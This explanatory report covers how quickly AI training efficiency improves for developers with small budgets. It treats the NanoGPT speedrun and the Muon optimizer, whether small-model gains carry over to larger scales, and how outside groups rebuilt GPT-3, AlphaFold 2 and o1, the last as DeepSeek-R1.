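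All these figures also exclude post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models helps about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost much more to run. Forethought suspects that this gain grows with scale too. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and small models seem to stop improving sooner. Nobody has yet measured how the gain varies with compute. A small developer can avoid part of the problem by starting from an open-weight model.

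### What small budgets do gain

From published results, Sanderson and colleagues estimate gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for the mixture of experts, and they call both compute-dependent. They estimate gains of about 1.7 times each for rotary encoding and layer normalization, which they call compute-independent because they help at every scale. The upper figure for the mixture of experts is doubtful because it comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the team acknowledges that the two models differ in many other ways.

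The experiments used nanoGPT, a compact open-source program, to train GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
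| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The tests stopped before multi-query attention or sparse attention gave any benefit. (Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.) The combined gain from the techniques that supposedly help equally at any amount of compute fell by almost half in the larger model. The drop may not be a real trend, because the tests covered only two model sizes and used much shorter training runs than usual. If it is real, these techniques help the smallest developers most.

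Compute-equivalent gain doesn't capture savings from running the same operations in less time. FlashAttention reorganises how a chip moves data during training and leaves the number of operations almost unchanged, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 1. But it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320, which would reduce the cost by about a third for a developer that rents chips by the hour.

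*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested more directly how much public knowledge helps on a small budget. It trained combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that budget, better data alone improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs alone by 3.7, measured on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Changing both improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so here too the gains overlap.

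This is about half the yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, but it covers a period that began after the Transformer was introduced. Developers could achieve this gain without access to a frontier lab, because every design and text collection was public. Open contests to train small models quickly have added further improvements.

Gains from better data may even favour small developers. Patel and Han suggest that a small model benefits from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, while a large model can learn from a lot of mediocre text and does worse if filtering leaves too little. Forethought cites a paper that similarly found it is best not to filter when there is enough compute. This pattern would partly offset the advantage that large budgets get from architecture. However, Patel and Han didn't test their explanation at larger scales, and they left out synthetic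 data and text from paid experts, which frontier labs use heavily.

### Faster estimates at a fixed level of ability

Some researchers follow a fixed level of ability over time and find much faster progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, combines estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, the author fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold a year in an average that weights the scores by the author's judgement. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

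One of the individual lines implies a yearly factor of 2 and another a factor of 30,000, and several rest on only two or three models. Picking the lowest compute figure at each score also tends to select erroneous ones, and the author had to correct some that had pushed an early result to 200-fold. Still, a commenter who called the method unreliable forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year, so the two disagreed more about precision than about whether the requirement is falling fast.

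*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures something different from the small-scale experiments. Its scores include the benefits of post-training, but its compute figures mostly leave out the compute used for it. Reasoning models also do more computation when they answer, which can replace some of the training. Newer models may have been trained more on the kinds of questions in the benchmarks. The paper also deliberately includes distilled models, on the grounds that developers will normally use existing models to build new ones.

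The model that reaches a given score with the least training compute may also need far more than a small developer has. As a check, the author compares two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It still took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3 and tens of thousands of times the largest budget that Patel and Han tested. The two results are compatible, since the compute needed for a given ability can fall very quickly for companies like Alibaba while the gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP remain modest.

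Epoch AI guesses that the training compute needed for a given ability, including post-training, falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to explain through algorithms alone, because the two models' designs are not that different. He thinks most of the gain comes from better data, including synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute.

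The price of using AI has also fallen quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score has dropped about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for about 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

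These are costs of running models, and they can fall without any improvement in training. Chips get cheaper, and competition cuts profit margins. A lab can also train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio calls for, which uses extra training compute but makes every later answer cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, tries to remove some of these effects. It covers only open models, to limit the influence of competition, and divides out falling hardware prices. The remaining gain, about threefold a year, is still in running models rather than training them.

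| Source | Yearly improvement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | Training compute with public designs and data, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Pre-training compute as budgets grew, mostly extrapolated |
| Ho and colleagues | nearly 3-fold | Pre-training compute for a given loss, across many models |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16- to 60-fold | Least training compute for a given benchmark score |
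| Roodman | 13-fold | Cost of running a model at a given benchmark score |

A paying customer gets the lower running costs without learning how the lab achieved them. A developer that the lab refuses to serve gets them only if an open-weight model offers the same ability. The catch-up rate for such a developer is also uncertain, because part of it comes from distillation. Nobody has separated that part cleanly, since companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. This suggests distillation isn't the whole explanation, though those studies may have kept some distilled models.

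## How open communities find and test improvements on small models

Since 2024, an online community has competed publicly in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest shows in detail how much people can improve efficiency with published research and a few dollars of computing time per experiment. Developers have since used Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun, to train large commercial models. Some other improvements probably help only small models, and identifying them requires larger experiments.

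### How the speedrun works

In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a program that trains the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch. The original run used 10 billion tokens of web text and took 90 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The same training took 45 minutes on eight of the newer H100 chips.

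Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, made this the starting point of a contest to train a model in the shortest time. Entrants use eight H100 GPUs, and the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on about 10 million held-out tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. At that loss, the model's uncertainty about the next token is about the same as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones (e^3.28 ≈ 27).

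Setting a record takes four steps:

1. A contributor takes the code of the current record and changes it. The rules allow changes to the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the low-level code, but not to the stream of training or validation text.

2. The contributor trains the model several times, because identical runs end with slightly different losses.

3. The logs have to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the average loss is 3.28 or lower. A method that only just reaches the target needs more runs to prove it.

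4. The contributor posts the code, the logs and a description on GitHub. Once the organisers accept the record, everyone else can build on it.

The organisers have tightened the rules when a trick defeated the purpose. After the 21st record, they banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds of training but needed about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

Eight H100s rent for about $24 an hour, so amateurs can afford a three-minute run, which costs about $1.20 plus the cost of a few minutes of setup. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, Dial (2025) explains how the record fell from three minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Dial came up with most of the changes after studying language models for six months outside work, with no job or colleagues in AI. Dial advises testing many plausible ideas quickly instead of trying to predict which will succeed. Dial also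 assumes that researchers at the frontier labs are well ahead of anything in the contest.

### From 45 minutes to seven seconds

By January 2025 contributors had brought the time just under three minutes, a 15-fold speedup in less than eight months. Five changes account for 5.6-fold of it:

| Change | Time in minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate and rotary encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 |
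| Muon, over two records | 31.4 → 22.3 | 1.41 |
| New activation function, extra normalization and better starting values | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 |
| Connections that carry early information past several layers, with other adjustments | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32 |
| A faster attention library, used with much longer passages | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 |

Most of the speedup came from doing fewer operations. Karpathy's program needed 10 billion tokens to reach the target, and the January 2025 record needed 0.73 billion, 13.7 times fewer. If each token took about as many operations as before, faster code contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.1. The split looks about the same for records up to early 2026.

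That small factor understates how much engineering contributed. Karpathy's code was already fast, which left less to gain. Muon's extra calculations also slowed training at first, until Jordan spread them across the eight chips and cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. Dial roughly estimates that engineering changes account for about a third of the seconds saved in 2025.

METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, looked at where the ideas came from. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reached 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR used an AI coding tool to help classify each one:

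| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 |

Much of what contributors achieved therefore came from reading and applying what others, including large companies, had published. Jordan credits two of the techniques to Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, and a later record used an idea from DeepSeek. If companies stopped publishing their techniques, the contest would lose a source of ideas, though it now depends less on published work. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records introduced new ideas. Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent and a person together, and Prime Intellect reports that agents it ran have since set records on a track that counts training steps.

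METR points out that the list includes only successes. Nobody knows how many failed experiments preceded each record, so the low cost of one run is a poor guide to the full cost of a discovery.

The contest's record time fell sharply in 2026. One record combined several changes and cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. In October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reached 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes. Brunborg used the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens most often follow a given sequence. During training, the model receives the most likely continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

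The hints greatly reduce the loss on text that the table contains. For example, the validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur only one to five times in the table's sources. A model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on such passages, while Brunborg's model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. But most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary material, such as stock phrases and advertisements.

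Using a lookup table is a real way to predict text faster, but it changes what the record measures. The table draws on 50 times as much text as the January 2025 record used for training, and much of the improvement comes from looking things up in it. The drop from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds is therefore weak evidence that developers can train a large network with a sixth of the compute.

Other researchers have copied the format. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, contributors took a small model that makes predictions from tables of data and cut its training time from 74 minutes to under one. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the NanoGPT records, with or without hints.

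### How Muon works

Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient for every matrix, which shows how to change its entries to reduce the loss. Optimizers usually average recent gradients into a momentum matrix, M, to smooth out noise.

*NorMuon* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined these matrices while training a model with 1.1 billion parameters and found that a few directions in the momentum were far stronger than the rest. An update that followed the momentum directly would change the model a lot in a few ways and hardly at all in others. Adam, the usual optimizer, evens this out only a little, because it adjusts each parameter separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole, keeping all the directions but giving them about the same strength.

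In symbols, every matrix has a decomposition M = U Σ Vᵀ, where U and V contain the directions and Σ contains their strengths, known as singular values. With G as the gradient, W as the weights, μ as the share of old momentum to keep and η as the learning rate, one step of Muon is

Mₜ = μ Mₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Oₜ = U Vᵀ

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η Oₜ

Leaving out Σ has the same effect as setting every strength to 1.

Calculating U and V exactly at every step would take too long. Muon instead scales M down to an overall size of 1, calls the result X, and repeats a cheaper calculation five times:

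X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each repetition keeps the directions the same and changes a strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. If one direction starts at 0.995 and another at 0.1, a tenfold difference, both are at about 0.7 after five repetitions. The results fall between roughly 0.7 and 1.1 rather than exactly at 1, but Jordan found that this hardly matters.

In the speedrun, a model trained with Muon needed about two thirds as much text to match one trained with Adam, and Muon's extra computation added less than 2 percent to the running time. Muon also uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two. Developers normally apply it only to the matrices in the middle layers and use Adam for the rest of the model.

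### From the speedrun to Kimi K2

Muon set its first speedrun record in October 2024. In the following year, Moonshot AI used it to train Kimi K2 and Zhipu AI used it for GLM-4.5 (Srivastava, 2025, *Muon in Modded NanoGPT*). Jordan never wrote a formal paper about Muon, seeing no link between how good an optimizer's published results look and whether it works. "I only trust speedruns," Jordan said. The public code and record times were enough to interest companies with far larger budgets.

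Jordan had worked out many of the idea's details before the speedrun, in an earlier contest to train image classifiers quickly. The fast approximation goes back to a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, which Bernstein sent to Jordan. This is a well-documented case of developers finding, testing and sharing an efficiency gain without using a closed lab's model or secrets.

Moonshot could not simply copy the method, however. In long runs, Muon learned quickly at first, but some of the weights then grew too large. The company fixed this by adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step:

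Wₜ = (1 − ηλ) Wₜ₋₁ − η Oₜ

Here λ sets the strength of the decay. In the speedrun, ordinary weight decay hurt more than it helped, because the runs ended before the weights could grow large enough to cause problems. Only a milder variant from October 2025 helped. Someone with eight chips and a three-minute target could have invented Muon, but would have had no reason to discover the correction that made it work for Moonshot.

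Improvements have moved both into and out of the speedrun. Zichong Li's team, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, developed NorMuon, a version of Muon that also evens out the updates between individual units of the network. Li then entered it in the speedrun and set a record. Closed labs may be using Muon too, so nobody outside them can tell whether Muon brought Moonshot and Zhipu closer to the leaders.

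### How much of the gain remains in larger models

The speedrun has a separate track for optimizers, which keeps the model and data fixed and counts training steps. AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, takes 5,625 steps to reach a loss of 3.279. Muon with weight decay takes 3,325, or 41 percent fewer. Researchers would call this a 69 percent speedup, because AdamW needs 1.69 times as many steps.

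In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that Muon with weight decay was only about 10 percent faster than AdamW on a model about ten times larger, with 1.2 billion parameters. This agrees with the first part of their work, from 2025, where the speedup of Muon and similar optimizers shrank from roughly 30 percent to 10 percent as models and datasets grew. Li's team got a similar result at 1.1 billion parameters. They found NorMuon about 22 percent more efficient than Adam and 11 percent more efficient than Muon, which implies that Muon was about 10 percent more efficient than Adam.

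These measurements suggest that Muon's benefits shrink with scale, at least for the ordinary version with weight decay, whereas METR suggests that they may grow.

Wen's team then found a way to keep more of the gain. In modern networks, normalization layers cancel out the overall size of many weight matrices, so only a matrix's direction affects the output. Its size still matters during training, because a step of a given length turns a small matrix further than a large one. Weight decay controls that turning speed indirectly, by keeping the matrices from growing. The team's method, Hyperball, controls it directly:

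Wₜ₊₁ = R · N(Wₜ − η R · N(uₜ))

N rescales a matrix to size 1, R is the weight matrix's initial size, and uₜ is the update that Muon or another optimizer computes. Every step therefore turns the matrix by about the same angle for a given learning rate.

Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the advantage increased with longer training.

| Comparison | Parameters | Speedup |
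|---|---|---|
| Muon with weight decay over AdamW, speedrun track | 124 million | 69% |
| Muon with weight decay over AdamW, Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | about 10% |
| NorMuon over Adam, Li and colleagues | 1.1 billion | about 22% |
| Muon with Hyperball over AdamW, Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 20–30% |

Contests on small models can also miss good methods. On the speedrun's optimizer track, Muon with Hyperball took the same 3,325 steps as Muon with weight decay and ended with a loss only 0.0008 lower. A contributor who tested Hyperball only there might well have given up on it. On the same track, NorMuon needed about 2 percent fewer steps than Muon, a smaller advantage than the 11 percent at 1.1 billion parameters. The experiments differ too much to establish a trend, but they show that a method's ranking on a 124-million-parameter model doesn't reliably predict its value elsewhere.

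Taken together, the speedrun's methods seem to have kept most of their benefit on a larger model. In October 2024 Jordan scaled up the code of the day to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense reasoning test for $233, a 2.5-fold saving on the $576 cost of Karpathy's version. At the time, the small model trained about 3.5 times as fast as the original. The two figures use different targets, so they are only roughly comparable. On the speedrun's other track, for a 350-million-parameter model, contributors also got most of their improvement by applying what had worked on the small one.

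### Why gains shrink

Uneven tuning can make a new method look better than it is. AdamW's 5,625-step result comes from a single baseline run, while contributors tuned Muon. That may explain some of the gap between the 69 percent speedup on the track and the roughly 30 percent that Wen's team found for smaller models.

Settings that work for a small model may also be wrong for a large one. When Wen's team varied the depth of its test models from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate shifted about threefold for AdamW and fourfold for Muon with weight decay. A developer who keeps the small model's learning rate will underestimate how well the method works at full size, and repeating the search at that size is expensive. With Hyperball, the best learning rate shifted only about 1.4-fold. This stability could help an outside developer more than the speedup itself, because it makes small experiments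 a better guide to large runs.

The length of training also matters. The January 2025 record used about 6 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla ratio is about 20 and commercial developers often use far more. The speedrun therefore favors methods that learn quickly early in training, such as Muon without weight decay. Hyperball starts slightly behind but pulls ahead as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run.

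A large model also divides its compute differently. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the table that represents them holds 31 percent of the parameters in the smallest version, compared with about 0.35 percent in GPT-3. If the table's share of the operations is similar, halving its computation saves roughly 15 percent in the small model and 0.2 percent in GPT-3. One unofficial speedrun entry took 2.77 minutes, when the record was just under three, by using a better tokenizer that nearly halved the vocabulary. Jordan notes that the model learned no more from each piece of text and was faster only because it had a smaller table to process.

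Muon also needed further engineering before it was useful at scale. It calculates each update from a whole matrix in one place, but developers of large models split each matrix across many chips. Li's team built a version to handle this. This version sends 33 to 50 percent more data between chips than Adam does, but the team overlapped the transfers with other calculations, so each step was only 3 percent slower.

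Some records depend on details of the contest. Dial noticed that training got faster when a group of minor settings had 56 or 72 members instead of 64, perhaps because of how the chips read memory. Jordan concedes that some techniques probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a limit on the size of the model's output scores. But Jordan took this limit from Google's Gemma 2, so even the contest's founder may find it hard to predict which methods will carry over to larger models.

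### Open recipes at larger sizes

Fully open projects can test methods at model sizes that speedrunners can't afford. Marin, which develops language models in public, has its own speedrun that trains models of different sizes at the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters. In that speedrun, models trained with Hyperball performed as well as models that were about 10 percent larger and trained with weight decay.

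Marin also used Muon with Hyperball to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 159 billion tokens. The final loss was 0.04 lower than when the same model was trained with AdamW. The run took about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 14,000 times as much as the January 2025 speedrun record and about a fortieth of GPT-3's training compute. Among these tests, this is the best public evidence that a modified speedrun method still helps at a moderately large scale. But it compares only one run with each optimizer, and the researchers chose the settings by hand, so tuning could account for some of the difference.

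Ai2, the non-profit institute behind the Olmo models, publishes the models' training data and code along with the weights, so outside developers can reuse the whole recipe. It also publishes the research behind its choices, including a paper that measured how large a batch of text can get before training wastes data. The paper found that developers can often increase the batch size safely as training goes on. Srivastava applied this idea to the speedrun and cut the record by 2 percent. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were also trained with increasing batch sizes.

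These projects cover an important middle range of model sizes, but their models are still much smaller than those of the frontier labs. Most of the tests described here also hold the data fixed and stop after pre-training, so outside developers can learn much more from them about choosing an optimizer than about collecting expert data or running reinforcement learning.

### What GPT-2 costs now

Karpathy has since built nanochat, a program for training small chat models that includes many of the speedrun's improvements. In a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy compared the cost of training a model with nanochat to that of training the largest GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU devices for a week, which at $8 an hour each comes to about $43,000. The nanochat model took 3.04 hours to train on eight H100s, for about $73, and its average score on 22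 tests was slightly higher. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. By February contributors had reduced the time to 2.76 hours, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Mintlify.

Cheaper hardware explains part of this. One of the 2019 devices cost $8 an hour and could perform about 420 trillion operations a second at its peak. An H100 costs about $3 an hour and performs about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. A dollar therefore buys 6 to 13 times as many operations as it did in 2019. Everything else accounts for a roughly 45- to 95-fold improvement, or 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year.

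"Everything else" includes new architectures and optimizers, better text, a better balance between model size and data, and code that keeps the chips busier. METR cites two analyses of only the number of operations needed to match GPT-2. In those analyses, the number fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured with public designs and data. So the 600-fold figure is consistent with the modest rates that other researchers have found for small budgets.

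An individual can now go well beyond GPT-2. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes how one person, working in the evenings, trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model in 43 hours. The model scored 0.384 on the test suite that Karpathy used, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2 and 0.310 for a version of nanochat that also cost about $1,000. Better methods explain only part of the improvement over nanochat, because Vergnes rented B200 chips, which provided more computation per dollar than the H100s used for nanochat. The run took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/200 of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

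## How quickly undisclosed methods have been rebuilt

In three well-documented cases, outside developers came close to matching a new kind of AI system without its weights or code. The fastest took four months and the slowest almost two years.

| Original system | Rebuilt version | Time after announcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months | About 2 percent less accurate |
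| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, 2020) | RoseTTAFold (academics) | about 7 months | Average score of 80, against 90 |
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | Similar on many benchmarks |

OpenAI had published most of GPT-3's method and very little of o1's, yet o1 was copied much sooner after its release. Something other than disclosure must have had a large effect on how long copying took.

### GPT-3

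*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, traced the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models using public sources and exchanges with about 30 experts. OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture and training settings but withheld the weights, the training code and the finished dataset. Two groups openly set out to copy the model. Meta succeeded with OPT-175B, while EleutherAI, an independent research collective, ended up with GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

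Missing code and data seem to have delayed the developers who rebuilt these methods by weeks or months rather than years. Cottier guesses that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. The lack of a suitable dataset delayed EleutherAI by about four more weeks. The settings that OpenAI did publish saved a developer copying its work roughly 8 percent of the compute, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 20 percent.

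Meta took 23 months mainly because it started late. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* estimates that the project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and that Meta had the finished model about four months before it published the results. That puts the start roughly 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months after the paper, but didn't describe it publicly for another year.

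Money and expertise held developers back more than secrecy did. According to Cottier, a developer with about $10 million for computing could have replicated GPT-3 with about four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. A developer with only $2 million would have needed the staff and hardware of one of the top three to seven AI labs.

Cottier also estimated a 70 percent chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed about their language models. They did, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 report a few months later. The developers in all of Cottier's cases had published their architectures and training settings, so GPT-3 is a poor guide to how long it takes to rebuild a method that a lab has not disclosed.

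### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a better test of rebuilding from limited information. The program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind demonstrated its accuracy in late 2020 at the CASP14 prediction contest but did not publish the full method until July 2021.

In the meantime, as Epoch AI understands it, outsiders knew only the outline of the method. A single network took in the aligned sequences of related proteins, compared them using attention (the Transformer's way of relating parts of its input) and produced a structure. The last stage gave equivalent results however the protein was rotated. Outsiders did not know the detailed architecture, the loss functions or DeepMind's improvements to training.

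A small academic team led from the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold with this knowledge. Its predictions for the CASP14 proteins scored about 80 out of 100 for similarity to the true shapes, while AlphaFold 2's scored about 90. The team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half its estimate for AlphaFold 2.

The remaining ten-point gap could be due to the details DeepMind withheld, the smaller training run, or both. The two teams published their papers on the same day, so the case can't show how long outsiders would have needed to close the gap on their own.

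### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) disclosed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Two charts showed accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rising with more training and with more time to think. The announcement did not give the algorithm, the training problems, the rewards or the amount of compute. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought, apart from a few examples, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

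DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, and o1 solved 79.2 percent. R1 did worse than o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions, scoring 71.5 percent to o1's 75.7 percent. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 solved 80 percent.

According to the peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and of a simpler version called R1-Zero, along with several smaller distilled models and samples of the data. The company also explained its training method and described some approaches that had failed.

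### Learning from checkable answers

To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model fresh from pre-training, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it on problems whose answers a computer can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's longer paper, describes the process:

1. Each training step uses 32 problems. A mathematics problem comes with its correct answer, and a coding problem with a set of tests.

2. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, giving its reasoning first and then its answer.

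3. Fixed rules score the attempts. There is one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to the required format.

4. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the whole group of 16.

5. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the fourth step gives each attempt i an "advantage", calculated from its reward r:

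Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four of 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the base model has to succeed some of the time.

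In the fifth step, the program increases the average over the group of

min(ρᵢ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β D

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model would write attempt i, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function limits the gain from moving this ratio away from 1. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version, and ε and β are settings. The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Older methods train a second large model to predict how well an attempt will turn out, but GRPO doesn't need one because it compares attempts with one another.

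R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. Its reasoning grew longer, and it checked its own work and tried other approaches more often. DeepSeek used no worked examples at this stage, though the base model's pre-training data included a lot of mathematical reasoning. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples.

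### Copies of R1 on small models

Other groups quickly reproduced parts of this work. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes several of their projects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started Open-R1 to rebuild the whole training process in public. SimpleRL-Reason, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and TinyZero, from UC Berkeley, tried to reproduce R1-Zero's behaviour in small models at low cost. By April 2025, the best open reproduction of R1-Zero with about 7 billion parameters solved 43.3 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 77.9 percent for the original. By May, a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), had compared the groups' training data, algorithms and rewards.

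The choice of starting model mattered a great deal. In DeepSeek's first trials, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the answers got longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. Reinforcement learning did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba had released the month before o1 came out. After this training, the model solved 22.3 percent of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. A group that had tried only the first two models could easily have concluded that o1 worked some other way.

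R1's release also let outsiders benefit from the method without rebuilding it. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning solved 47.0 percent of AIME 2024 problems. A model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's outputs solved 72.6 percent.

### What the compute estimates compare

Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, more speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. This tenfold difference is mostly a difference between the two base models, so it is almost no evidence of how efficiently DeepSeek rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method. Most of R1's compute went into pre-training its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For o1, Epoch assumed that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively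 little compute.

The reasoning training itself was cheap. Soon after the release, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but the estimate relied on a guess about how many attempts the model made at each step. DeepSeek later reported that R1-Zero, R1 and the data for fine-tuning took 147,000 chip-hours in total, worth about $294,000. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, which would put the total between 3 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, much less than the earlier estimate.

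DeepSeek's two main training runs for reasoning models lasted 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips, less than 12 days in total. A developer that already has a strong base model can therefore adopt a method like this without the months of pre-training that a new architecture would require. Epoch AI has also heard that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This is hearsay, but DeepSeek's training times make it believable.

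### Why rebuilding can be fast

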